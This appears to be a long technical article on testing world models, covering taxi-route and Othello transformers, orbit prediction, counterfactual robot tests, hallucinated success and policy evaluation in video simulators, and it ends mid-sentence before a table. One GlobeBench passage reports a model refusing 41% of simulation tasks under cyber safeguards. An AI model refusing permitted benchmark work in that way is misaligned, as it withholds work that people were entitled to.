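A world model can predict a reasonable next event and still be wrong about the current state. The apple picker's model, for example, may treat a full crate and a nearly full one as the same. These mistakes are easiest to study in small worlds with exact rules, such as board games and street grids, because the tester always knows the true state. The tested model is usually a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which reads a list of moves and predicts the next one.

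### Two routes to one junction

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can score highly on next-move accuracy without tracking the state of the game. In the paper's version of Connect 4, the board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players drop disks until every column is full. A model that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because a column is rarely full.

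Their own tests compare continuations of more than one move. They assume that the world is a finite automaton, which is a list of states with fixed rules for which moves are legal in each state and where each move leads. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that for any two states of the smallest such automaton, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of only the next move can miss the difference.

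Sequence compression measures whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. Suppose two taxis leave the same corner for the station. One drives north and then east, the other east and then north, and both arrive at junction J. The turns "north, west" are legal from J after either route. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above a threshold, here 1%. The pair of routes scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 if it accepts a continuation, such as "north, west", after only one.

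Sequence distinction measures whether the model tells different states apart. Junction K, a block east of J, also allows a taxi to go north or east, but the street north of K ends after one block. "North, north" is therefore legal from J and illegal from K. A model that confuses J with K would still pass a next-turn test at both. To score distinction, the tester lists the shortest continuations that are legal from J and illegal from K, and compares them with the ones that separate the two junctions according to the model:

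recall = true separating continuations that the model recognises ÷ all true ones

precision = the model's separating continuations that are correct ÷ all the model's

If there are four true items and the model recognises three of them but adds two false ones, its recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/5.

### The taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin and destination followed by a list of compass directions. The routes were of three kinds: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. For the detour test, they replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and checked whether the model still produced a valid route to the destination.

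| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The next-turn figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. A linear probe also recovered the taxi's current junction from each model with at least 91% accuracy, so neither next-turn accuracy nor the probe indicated that performance would collapse under detours.

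Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. Their algorithm kept the real junctions and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false street only when a generated turn required one. The map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random. The researchers concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the true street map.

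*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) overturned part of that conclusion by examining the random-walk model's internals. The researchers found a distinct internal code for almost every junction, and could identify the taxi's current junction with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of junctions. From a junction's code and a legal turn, a linear probe found the correct next junction 89% of the time. The model also used these codes to choose turns. When the researchers replaced the code for the taxi's real position with that of another junction near the goal, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials. When they used a random junction's code instead, it did so in 8%.

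The errors arose because the model sometimes lost track of the current junction, even though its map was good. The codes for thousands of junctions share a small part of the network's internal space, so they overlap. On long rides that were still far from the goal, the signal for the current junction weakened, and the code for a wrong junction could become stronger. States in which the ride was at least 60 moves long and still 20 or more moves from the goal made up 5.4% of the map test but 0.1% of training, a clear case of distribution shift.

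A low compression score can reflect the difficulty of the remaining trip rather than a failure to recognise the junction. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the model recognised the right junction at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under adversarial detours from 63% to 72%.

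The practical finding that the model goes wrong under detours holds. But to fix this, an engineer should add long, difficult rides to the training data instead of trying to teach the model the streets again. The original diagnosis still looks right for the models trained on shortest paths, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13–17% of junctions.

Other training methods improve the scores, though not always together. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, also trained the network to predict its own next latent state from the current one and the next turn. This encourages it to keep everything it needs from the past in one compact state. They used the random-walk data and made six passes through it instead of one:

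| Training method | Compression | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several turns ahead | 0.64 | 95% |
| JTP, another multi-turn method | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next turn and next latent state | 0.71 | 95% |

JTP scored half as high as ordinary training on compression but handled detours slightly better, so compression is a poor substitute for testing detours directly. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) does report better compression and greater robustness to detours from predicting several turns ahead, but its detour test was much milder, changing only 1% of turns.

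### What a decodable board proves

Researchers had already argued over internal maps in Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves, without seeing a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) showed that small non-linear networks could read the colour of each square from its activations, while linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) attributed the poor results to the wrong choice of labels. It found that Othello-GPT represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and that a linear probe works with these labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe works even on a single-layer version.

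A probe can find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, researchers edited the activations to represent a different Othello board, and the predicted moves changed to fit it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the board representation helps cause the predictions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the earlier probing and instead compares the representations that seven models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, learned from Othello, which it considers more direct evidence that the models learned the board. But similar representations could mean that the models learned the same shortcut.

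A network's internal representation of the board may be unreliable even if the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues compared two Othello models, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Both did about equally well on next-move tests and probes, but only the synthetic-game model did well on the compression and distinction tests. When they forced unexpected moves, the synthetic-game model kept playing almost perfectly, while the championship model failed immediately. Championship games, like shortest taxi routes, cover only a narrow part of what the rules allow.

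### Planets and the force law

The network may also use its board only for predicting moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this with an inductive bias probe, which examines how a trained model generalises when it learns something new. For Othello, the tester assigns 0 or 1 to every possible board at random, fine-tunes the model on a few game histories with these labels, and records its predictions for other histories. The tester repeats this with many random labellings and calculates

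respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

A model that tracks the Othello board would give two move histories the same label whenever they lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state (treating identical boards alike) and 0.62 for distinguishing state (telling different boards apart). The same network without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved the first score and had lowered the second.

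The trained models tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, the predicted board often had wrong squares but the correct set of legal moves. The model had recovered enough of the board for its original task.

Their best-known experiment uses planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits, and its predictions of the next position were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law behind its answers. Newton's law is

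F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

For one sample of solar systems, the search instead returned

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time. The strange formulas are only the best fit to poor predictions, so they are evidence that the transformer had not learned Newton's law, rather than that it had learned some other law.

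Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the design of the transformer. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to past positions during training, so that small errors did not build up. What the network learned then depended on how much of the past it could see:

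| Positions visible | Linear probe for force, R² | Linear probe for the shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two positions, the network represented Newton's forces. Given a hundred, it represented the orbit as an ellipse, as Kepler did, and predicted more accurately. So a transformer can fail a test for forces because it has learned a different, correct description that suits its task better. But the comparison with the 2025 result is incomplete, because Liu and colleagues used a single planet and a fixed strength of gravity, so force depended only on position. They also probed the network's activations without testing how it learned new tasks.

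### Which distinctions a model needs

One objection to all these tests is that a model needs only the distinctions its task uses. Yu and colleagues discuss this as "representation sufficiency", and value equivalence rests on the same idea. The taxi model trained on shortest paths found a true shortest path for 97% of new trips, so the accuracy of its map would not matter to a passenger on an ordinary trip.

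The reply works well for states whose differences never show up in the task. A program that only has to make a legal Othello move can safely treat two boards with the same legal moves as the same. Grouping states this way can even help. In the random-walk taxi model, junctions with the same legal turns have similar codes, so when the model confuses two of them, the next turn is usually still legal.

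A model's failure to track the true state can show up when the task changes. For example, two Othello boards with the same legal moves may have different players in the lead. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to predict which colour held more squares, those with better inductive bias scores tended to do better. Even a small change can cause failures. When 1% of turns were replaced with random detours, the shortest-path taxi model's valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

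The reply is a less convincing defence of poor compression, because no navigation task requires a model to treat one junction as two. A better defence is that the test can exaggerate the problem. If a legal turn has a probability of 1.2% after one route and 0.8% after another, the 1% threshold makes this negligible difference count as an error.

### Explore first, then answer

When a model will have many uses, testers can ask several kinds of question about the same world. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called WorldTest. The agent first explores an environment without reward and can reset it as often as it likes. It is then scored only on its behaviour in a new challenge based on that environment, so the same test works for people and for any kind of model.

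AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks for each:

- *Masked-frame prediction.* The agent sees a partly hidden sequence and chooses the missing content of the last frame from six options.
- *Change detection.* One of the world's rules changes during the test, and the agent must report when. A late answer earns partial credit, and an early one earns none.
- *Planning.* The agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, this time without resets.

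Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People scored near the maximum and outperformed every model on all three tasks, while the models often failed. The comparison somewhat favours people because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, whereas each model had one attempt. The models are more than a year old, so the gap may have narrowed.

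Differences in exploration probably explain part of the gap. People used resets for about an eighth of their actions and often repeated similar moves afterwards, like an experimenter repeating a trial with one change. Resets and waiting together made up less than 7% of each model's actions, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. An agent that never runs the right experiment can fail even if it reasons soundly about what it has seen. Some models also kept applying rules they had learned earlier when the test contradicted those rules.

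### Language models as simulators

Developers also use language models to simulate software and games for other AI agents to practise in. The simulator reads the history and the agent's latest action, then writes the environment's response. An agent may try anything, so the simulator must track much more than the legal next moves.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), by Wang, Todd and colleagues, judged GPT-4 unreliable at tracking the true state in text games. On the same data, *RLVR-World* (2025) found that all the models it tested did much better when the action left the state unchanged.

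*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models on 1,632 tasks from code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. The correct response to each action came from running the action in a real program. GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1%, and 631 tasks were not solved by any model. Two models built as text simulators scored 14.5% and 5.2%. The ranking is unfair to some Claude models because it counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the tasks, mostly because of safeguards against cyber misuse, but passed about 45% of the rest.

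Average success was 43% when the action changed nothing, 27% when it changed only objects named in the action, and 5% when it also changed objects that were not named. But GPT-6 Astra scored 34% in the last case.

One long task resembles the taxi model's problem. Permission to change a resource depended on a number that earlier actions had set or changed 49 times but never displayed. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89, and allowed the request. Grok 4.6 lost track of the number and arrived at 262, then applied every rule correctly to that value and refused the request.

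Nearly all of these tasks are long, artificial audits in which one wrong value makes the whole answer fail, so the 5% figure does not show that indirect effects make them hard. Each task also tests a single response after a true history, so GlobeBench does not measure how errors grow when a simulator continues from its own output.

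## Tests that change the actions

A replay test such as WorldOracle can reveal when a model predicts success for a grasp that actually missed, but only for recorded actions. A planner also has to compare actions that no one has tried. A counterfactual test therefore starts twice from the same state, applies different actions each time, and checks whether the predicted difference in outcome matches the real one.

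### Two branches from one state

Yu and colleagues define two measures for such tests. Both use a feature map Φ, which reduces a trajectory τ to the quantities that matter for the task, such as object positions or contacts, and a distance d between the results. The interventional prediction error (IPE) is the average distance between the predicted trajectory τ̂ and the real one:

IPE = E[d(Φ(τ̂), Φ(τ))]

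The tester chooses which histories and action sequences to average over, including actions that the people or policies that generated the training data would not have taken.

The action-effect comparison takes two action sequences, a and a′, from the same history. It measures how far apart their outcomes are in reality and in the model:

Δ_real = d(Φ(τᵃ), Φ(τᵃ′))

Δ_model = d(Φ(τ̂ᵃ), Φ(τ̂ᵃ′))

Suppose a gripper surrounds an apple on a table. In one branch it closes and rises 20 cm, and in the other it stays open and rises the same distance. The model moves the arm correctly but lifts the apple both times:

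| Final state, in cm | Gripper height | Finger gap | Apple height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close and rise, real | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| Close and rise, predicted | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| Stay open and rise, real | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Stay open and rise, predicted | 20 | 10 | 20 |

If d adds up the absolute differences, the prediction error is 0 cm in the first branch and 20 cm in the second, so the IPE is 10 cm. The real action effect is 3 + 20 = 23 cm, but the model's is 3 cm. The model would pass a test that only checked whether the video changes with the command, because the fingers stay open. If Φ covered only the arm and fingers, the IPE would be zero.

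IPE and the action effect can each miss an error that the other detects. A model that predicted the apple would rise only if the gripper stayed open would have the correct action effect, 23 cm, but an IPE of 20 cm. A model that predicted the apple's position 5 cm too high in both branches would have an IPE of 5 cm but the correct action effect, and a planner using it would still choose to close the gripper.

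### Why models learn to predict success

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and engineers often filter out the failures, so the first image predicts the outcome almost as well as the commands do. *MiraBench* describes the resulting model as a product of two factors:

p(video | image, actions) ∝ p_prior(video | image) × p_residual(video | image, actions)

For example, the image alone may make success 99 times as likely as failure, while the command to stay open makes failure 10 times as likely as success. Multiplying the two odds of success, 99 and 1/10, still gives 9.9 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

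This factorisation is a hypothesis, but *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified model that predicts success or failure. If each situation in the data comes with only one action, a model that ignores actions can fit the data as well as any model that uses them. If a success and a failure from the same situation are added, a model that ignores actions can do no better on that pair than predict 50% for both, giving a total log loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses actions can bring the loss close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training on one action per situation produces a model that ignores actions, since a network may learn what actions do from similar situations.

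Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dWorldEval*, attribute the problem to the architecture instead. Many robot world models adapt a network pretrained to generate video and add the actions as a side input, but the network's strong visual expectations can override the actions. The dWorldEval model converts images, instructions and actions into one sequence of tokens and processes them together. Its predictions followed failing actions better than those of three adapted video models trained on the same robot data. But the models also started from different pretrained networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they handle actions.

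### Shuffled and reversed actions

To measure how well a model follows actions, Li and colleagues introduced Δ-LPIPS. They subtract each frame from one a few steps later, which removes the static background, and do the same for the real video. They then use LPIPS, the learned perceptual distance, to compare the two images of change. Lower scores are better. On LIBERO, they tested successful runs by a fully trained policy and failures by undertrained ones:

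| Model | Δ-LPIPS, successes | Δ-LPIPS, failures | Ordinary LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| dWorldEval | 0.315 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.220 |
| WorldGym | 0.347 | 0.650 | 0.218 |
| WorldEval | 0.423 | 0.701 | 0.262 |

WorldGym and dWorldEval have nearly the same ordinary LPIPS, but WorldGym's Δ-LPIPS is nearly twice as high on failures as on successes. In one example, WorldGym turned a missed grasp into a successful pickup. But the successes and failures are separate recordings that don't branch from the same state, so some of the increase may come from unfamiliar scenes rather than unfamiliar actions.

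A second check shuffles actions across examples but keeps each example's history and instruction. The tester still compares each prediction with the original outcome. If the model ignored the actions, its error would stay the same. dWorldEval's error, measured by Δ-LPIPS, rose from 0.324 to 0.697, so the model does use them. The check cannot show whether the model predicted the right results for the substituted actions, because nobody executed those actions from the same starting states.

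The round-trip test runs a sequence of actions forward and then their inverses, and compares the final predicted image with the first. dWorldEval's LPIPS was 0.130 with 5 action chunks in each direction and 0.243 with 20. Without its memory of earlier frames, the model scored 0.177 and 0.411. The test doesn't require executing the actions in the real world, but a model that never moved anything would get a perfect score, so Li and colleagues caution against using it to compare models that don't follow actions. It also works only for reversible actions, which rules out tasks such as twisting an apple off a branch.

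### Actions that should fail

*MiraBench* edits successful command sequences so that the task should fail. The six edits weaken the grip, release the object early, open the hand before the arm arrives, shake the arms, tilt the wrists, or make the arm overshoot. World models that take text receive a description instead, such as an attempt to lift an apple with 0.1 newton of grip force. A model judge then compares seven late frames from the normal prediction with the matching frames from the edited one. If the object is in the same place or state in most pairs, the case counts as optimism bias. The score is the share of cases without this bias.

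Scores for preserving failures ranged from 12.8% to 87.2% across 12 model configurations. Further training on demonstrations from the GR-1 humanoid robot raised the smaller DreamDojo model's success on normal commands from 14% to 92%, but lowered its score for preserving failures from 48.7% to 23.1%. One would expect this if successful demonstrations teach a model to predict success. The larger DreamDojo model scored 12.8% on preserving failures before and after such training.

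The judge checks whether two predictions look alike, not whether the edited one succeeds, so these scores partly measure something other than hallucinated success. Before the further training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of normal tasks, so in many of the pairs that counted as bias, both predictions were probably failures. Wan 2.1 had the highest score, but it completed only 58% of normal tasks, and an unstable prediction can differ from the other in its pair for reasons unrelated to the edit. On Happy Horse's videos, the judge found only a third of the cases that people had marked as biased, so that model's score of 56.4% is probably too high.

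MiraBench also treats every edited sequence as a failure without executing any of them. When Xu and colleagues ran the same six kinds of edit in the LIBERO simulator, 1,196 of 1,680 edited sequences still succeeded, including 53% of those at the highest severity. The robot and tasks were different, so these rates do not apply to MiraBench, but some of the predicted successes it counts as bias may be correct.

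### Pairs with verified outcomes

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by executing every edited sequence and recording the result. They leave the actions before the edit unchanged and vary how severe the edit is. Each test pair contains an original sequence that succeeded and an edited one that failed when executed from the same starting point.

They applied these tests to released versions of two systems. Cosmos Policy predicts future images and a value that indicates how likely the task is to succeed. If V is that value, x the situation, and a⁺ and a⁻ the successful and failing actions, the value gap is

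Δ_SF = average of V(x, a⁺) − V(x, a⁻)

On 484 real failures from LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's four task suites, Cosmos Policy's predicted value averaged 0.603 for the successful actions and 0.601 for the failing ones. It gave 79% of the failures a value above 0.5, a share called "value optimism". In a version of Cosmos Policy for the two-armed ALOHA robot, freezing the commands, reversing their order or opening both grippers changed the predicted value by less than 0.01.

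Ctrl-World predicts video, so Xu and colleagues encode its last predicted frames and compare them with real images of both outcomes:

s = distance to the failed outcome − distance to the successful outcome

A positive s means the prediction looks more like the success. After Ctrl-World was adapted to a real Franka arm using only successful demonstrations of picking up and placing a cup, 65 of 71 real failures had a positive s.

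This score is meaningful only if the model's image error is smaller than the visible difference between success and failure. Xu and colleagues withdrew an earlier conclusion about a sponge task after finding that it failed this check. The score can also overstate how optimistic the model is. For 15 failing sequences, it classed 13 of the adapted model's predictions as successes, while most human raters saw success in only 8.

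### Repair by counterfactual training

Xu and colleagues' repair method, CureWM, continues training a released model without changing its architecture or loss. For LIBERO, they supplemented the original data with 242 verified failures and 580 edited sequences that still succeeded, all from LIBERO-Goal. The table compares CureWM with a baseline trained for just as long on the original data alone. AUROC is the probability that a random success gets a higher value than a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

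| Suite | Value optimism | AUROC | Successes marked as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.50 → 0.74 | 31% → 38% |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 36% → 35% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 0.47 → 0.59 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 99% → 99% |

A model can have low optimism and still be unable to tell failures from successes. This happened on LIBERO-10 (last row), where the model rarely mistook a failure for a success because it gave nearly everything a low value. Results also varied between training runs, with optimism on LIBERO-Goal ranging from 30% to 43% across four CureWM models.

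The model learned more from failures with a matching success than from ordinary failures. In a shorter comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 of these counterfactual failures and another on 140 new failures by a policy, with the same number per task and the same added successes. The value gap was 0.124 with counterfactual failures and 0.014 with policy failures. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the starting point that each counterfactual failure shares with its matching success may not explain the whole difference.

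Checking the outcomes of the edited sequences also mattered. When Xu and colleagues labelled every edited sequence a failure, the model learned to give successful actions a low value, 0.147 on average. Its optimism was lower than CureWM's on the training failures (10% compared with 17%) but higher on new failures (58% compared with 30%).

On the real arm, CureWM made success-like predictions for 10 of 30 failing sequences, compared with 27 for the baseline. For the first 15 sequences, most human raters saw no successes in CureWM's predictions. CureWM was trained on 145 trajectories and the baseline on only 31, so the extra data may explain some of the improvement. Adding 24 successful edited sequences to the baseline's training data did not reproduce the improvement.

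The repair does not reliably extend to new kinds of failure. When training left out tilted wrists, optimism on tilted-wrist failures was 72%, against 68% for the released model. Even when training included them, the model marked 68% of successful tilted-wrist sequences as failures, up from 35%. The LIBERO-Goal test also overlaps with the training data, since only 53 of its 484 failures came from demonstrations outside the original training set.

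Better predictions also did not lead to better control. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, the share of failures detected at 75% of the episode rose from 53% to 70% with a false-positive rate of 10%, but the model's training data included those rollouts. On separate drawer and door rollouts, the best version raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.84, but it opened the drawer in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 28 for the released model. Another version opened it in only 17. Using the predicted value to choose among several candidate actions produced no established gain in task success either.

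### Where matched pairs come from

In a simulator, a tester can save the state, run one action sequence, restore the state and run another. *OnlineWM* (2026) builds this kind of check into training. It uses a simulator to find errors caused by the action rather than by a complicated scene, then trains the model on counterfactual examples. The simulated outcomes are only as realistic as the simulator's physics, and an incorrect friction value can make a secure grasp slip.

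Even in a simulator, replaying the same commands may not produce the same outcome. Xu and colleagues discarded 7 of 90 successful LIBERO demonstrations because they failed when replayed unchanged. Without first replaying the unedited commands, a tester could blame the edit for a failure that would have happened anyway.

On a real robot, the tester has to put the objects back by hand or with a script before trying a different action. If an apple ends up a few millimetres from its first position, the second grasp may miss for that reason alone. Repeating the same commands after several resets shows how much the outcome varies when the actions stay the same. If changing the action changes the outcome by no more than that, the result is not evidence that the action mattered.

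Testers can also mislabel the outcome. In a test with coloured cubes, Xu and colleagues used the final gap between the robot's fingers to tell whether it was holding a cube. But the gap is the same for every cube, so they also had to use the cubes' known positions to check that the robot had picked the right one.

Where resets are impractical, Yu and colleagues suggest rebuilding the real scene in a simulator or matching similar segments from existing recordings. Rebuilding adds errors in the objects' shapes, weights and friction. Matching requires no new trials, but two moments that look alike on camera may differ in something that influenced the operator, such as whether the apple's stem had started to come loose.

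## Using a world model to score policies

A laboratory with eight versions of an apple-picking policy will want to find the best one without running them all for days on a robot arm. According to Ma and colleagues, 2,500 test trials of the robot policy OpenVLA took 100 hours of human work. A world model could replace much of this work if the same policies do well in both the model and reality.

### Running a policy inside the model

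Each trial starts from a real camera image. The policy receives the image and an instruction, such as "put the apple in the crate", and chooses a short series of actions. The world model predicts the images that would follow, the policy chooses its next actions based on those images, and the loop continues until a time limit. A person or a model then judges whether the task succeeded. The tester repeats this from many starting images, and the share of successes is the policy's predicted success rate.

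Because the test is closed-loop, the predicted and real trials may soon look quite different, so the tester compares success rates instead of frames.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang built an early system of this kind, now called WorldGym, in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025). They trained one video model on recordings from several robots and had GPT-4o judge success from a sample of frames. Checked against the LIBERO simulator, the world model ranked the policies correctly but got their success rates wrong. It undervalued actions from the policy that had supplied training data and overvalued unfamiliar ones.

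That kind of bias can reverse a ranking when two policies have similar success rates. Suppose the true success rate is 60% for a familiar policy and 50% for an unfamiliar one. If the model underestimates the first by six percentage points and overestimates the second by six, they score 54% and 56%, and the laboratory picks the worse policy.

### Correlation and rank violation

Testers usually report two measures of agreement. Let xᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, yᵢ its rate in the model, and x̄ and ȳ the averages. The Pearson correlation is

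r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and about 0 if there is no linear relation.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. It comes from SIMPLER, a project that tested robot policies in conventional simulators. For each policy, the tester finds all the others that the model puts on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real difference in success rate among them. MMRV is the average over the n policies:

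MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| × vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the model orders policies i and j differently from reality, and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Take four policies:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Rate in the model | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Overstatement | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Largest rank violation | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

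The correlation is 0.089/√(0.2 × 0.0561), or about 0.84. The model swaps only B and C, whose real success rates differ by 0.20, so the MMRV is 0.4/4 = 0.1. The model overstates success by 0.30 on average, even though both numbers look respectable. A laboratory using it to choose a policy would correctly pick A, but if the laboratory used it to judge whether C was ready for an orchard, it would expect 86% success and get 40%.

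A constant error, such as an extra 0.1 on every success rate in the model, changes neither measure, so the average error has to be reported separately. The definition of MMRV also needs checking, because the survey by Yu and colleagues uses differences in rank instead of success rate. Under that version, swapping two neighbouring policies adds the same penalty whether their success rates differ by one percentage point or by twenty.

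### Gemini policies in a Veo simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) tested eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy for a two-armed robot. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict the robot's four camera views from a sequence of robot poses. Each version attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction inside the model, for eight seconds each, and people scored the videos. Some instructions were rephrased, contained typing errors or were in other languages. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, but they ranked the versions accurately and had a strong linear relation to the real rates.

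The team then tried scenes unlike the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle to a photograph from the overhead camera. A second version of Veo 2 filled in the other three camera views. To check the predictions, the team rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. They ran more than 1,600 real trials across the whole study, including those in ordinary scenes.

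For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that soft toys would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. Results from real trials broadly matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The correlation is a rough estimate because it covers only a few kinds of change for one policy. The videos also suggested that many failures occurred because the policy reached for an object familiar from training instead of the one named in the instruction. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

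Across five versions of the policy, the predictions tracked real performance better for backgrounds and soft toys than for unfamiliar objects. All five versions did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

The safety trials used scenes that would be risky to set up. Gemini 2.5 Pro filtered generated scenes and requests, keeping those with a hazard and an ambiguity that could be resolved only by looking at the image. For example, a request might be "pick up the bottle" when the scene had several bottles and at least one was unsafe to handle. The team left out requests that were dangerous whatever the policy did, because a filter could reject those without simulation. Policies behaved unsafely in some of the simulated scenes, and the team reproduced examples on the real robot. The simulator can therefore find real hazards, but these reproductions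 don't show how many it missed.

### GigaWorld-1 and WMBench

The abstract of *GigaWorld-1* refers to more than 324,000 simulated policy rollouts paired with real executions, but each rollout is a short segment, not a full attempt at a task. Ma and colleagues sampled the rollouts from the entries of over 100 teams in a public challenge and chained 20 to 30 together to make each episode, giving roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. Three people independently scored each episode, and a senior annotator made spot checks.

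The benchmark behind the challenge, WMBench, has 2,989 real trajectories from eight tasks, about half from human operators and half from versions of one policy. Annotators compared each simulated episode with its real counterpart. They gave 3 points for the right outcome in a good video, 2 for the right outcome in a flawed video, 1 for the wrong outcome in a stable video and 0 for the wrong outcome in a collapsing one.

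To reduce the human work, Ma and colleagues trained a model judge to give the same scores. On more than 5,000 videos, its scores matched people's exactly 87.8% of the time and were within one point 99.2% of the time, which they call near-perfect agreement. The second figure is much less impressive than it looks, because scores of 1 and 2 count as within one point even though they differ on whether the world model predicted the right outcome.

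The paper's headline improvement is that GigaWorld-1 beats the video model Wan 2.2 by 14.9% on what the introduction calls "evaluator-alignment metrics". This score averages six measures of the video, including aesthetic quality, and does not compare success rates. One of the six, semantic alignment, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human scores.

More direct evidence comes from four tasks in which policies acted inside the model, such as putting a banana in a basket and folding a paper box. Success rates in GigaWorld-1 were closer to real success rates than those in three challenge entries, two of which greatly overestimated success. Ma and colleagues expect false predictions of success after failed contact to remain a problem.

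Their experiments also suggest that a world model would score policies better if it received actions drawn as maps aligned with the image. A small Wan model that received actions through cross-attention, a common way to add side information, scored 0.162 on how well the predicted arm followed its real path, barely above the 0.158 of a version that received no actions. Drawing the actions as maps raised the score to 0.353.

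### ProWorld

*ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of earlier simulators. One concerns the robot's own measurements, such as its joint positions and the gap between its fingers, which many policies read along with the images. Some simulators calculate these measurements from the commands, as if the robot always carried them out exactly. If the robot closes its gripper on an apple, the calculated gap is zero, but the real gap is the width of the apple. A policy that checks the gap could then act as if the gripper had missed the apple. ProWorld instead predicts the measurements together with the video.

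The other weakness is hallucinated success, which training on successful demonstrations encourages. Wang and colleagues replayed successful grasps in a conventional simulator with the arm slightly displaced and kept the attempts that failed to lift the object. These failures made up 10% of the data for the final round of training.

They tested three policies on four tasks with a real robot and compared the twelve success rates with those in three world models:

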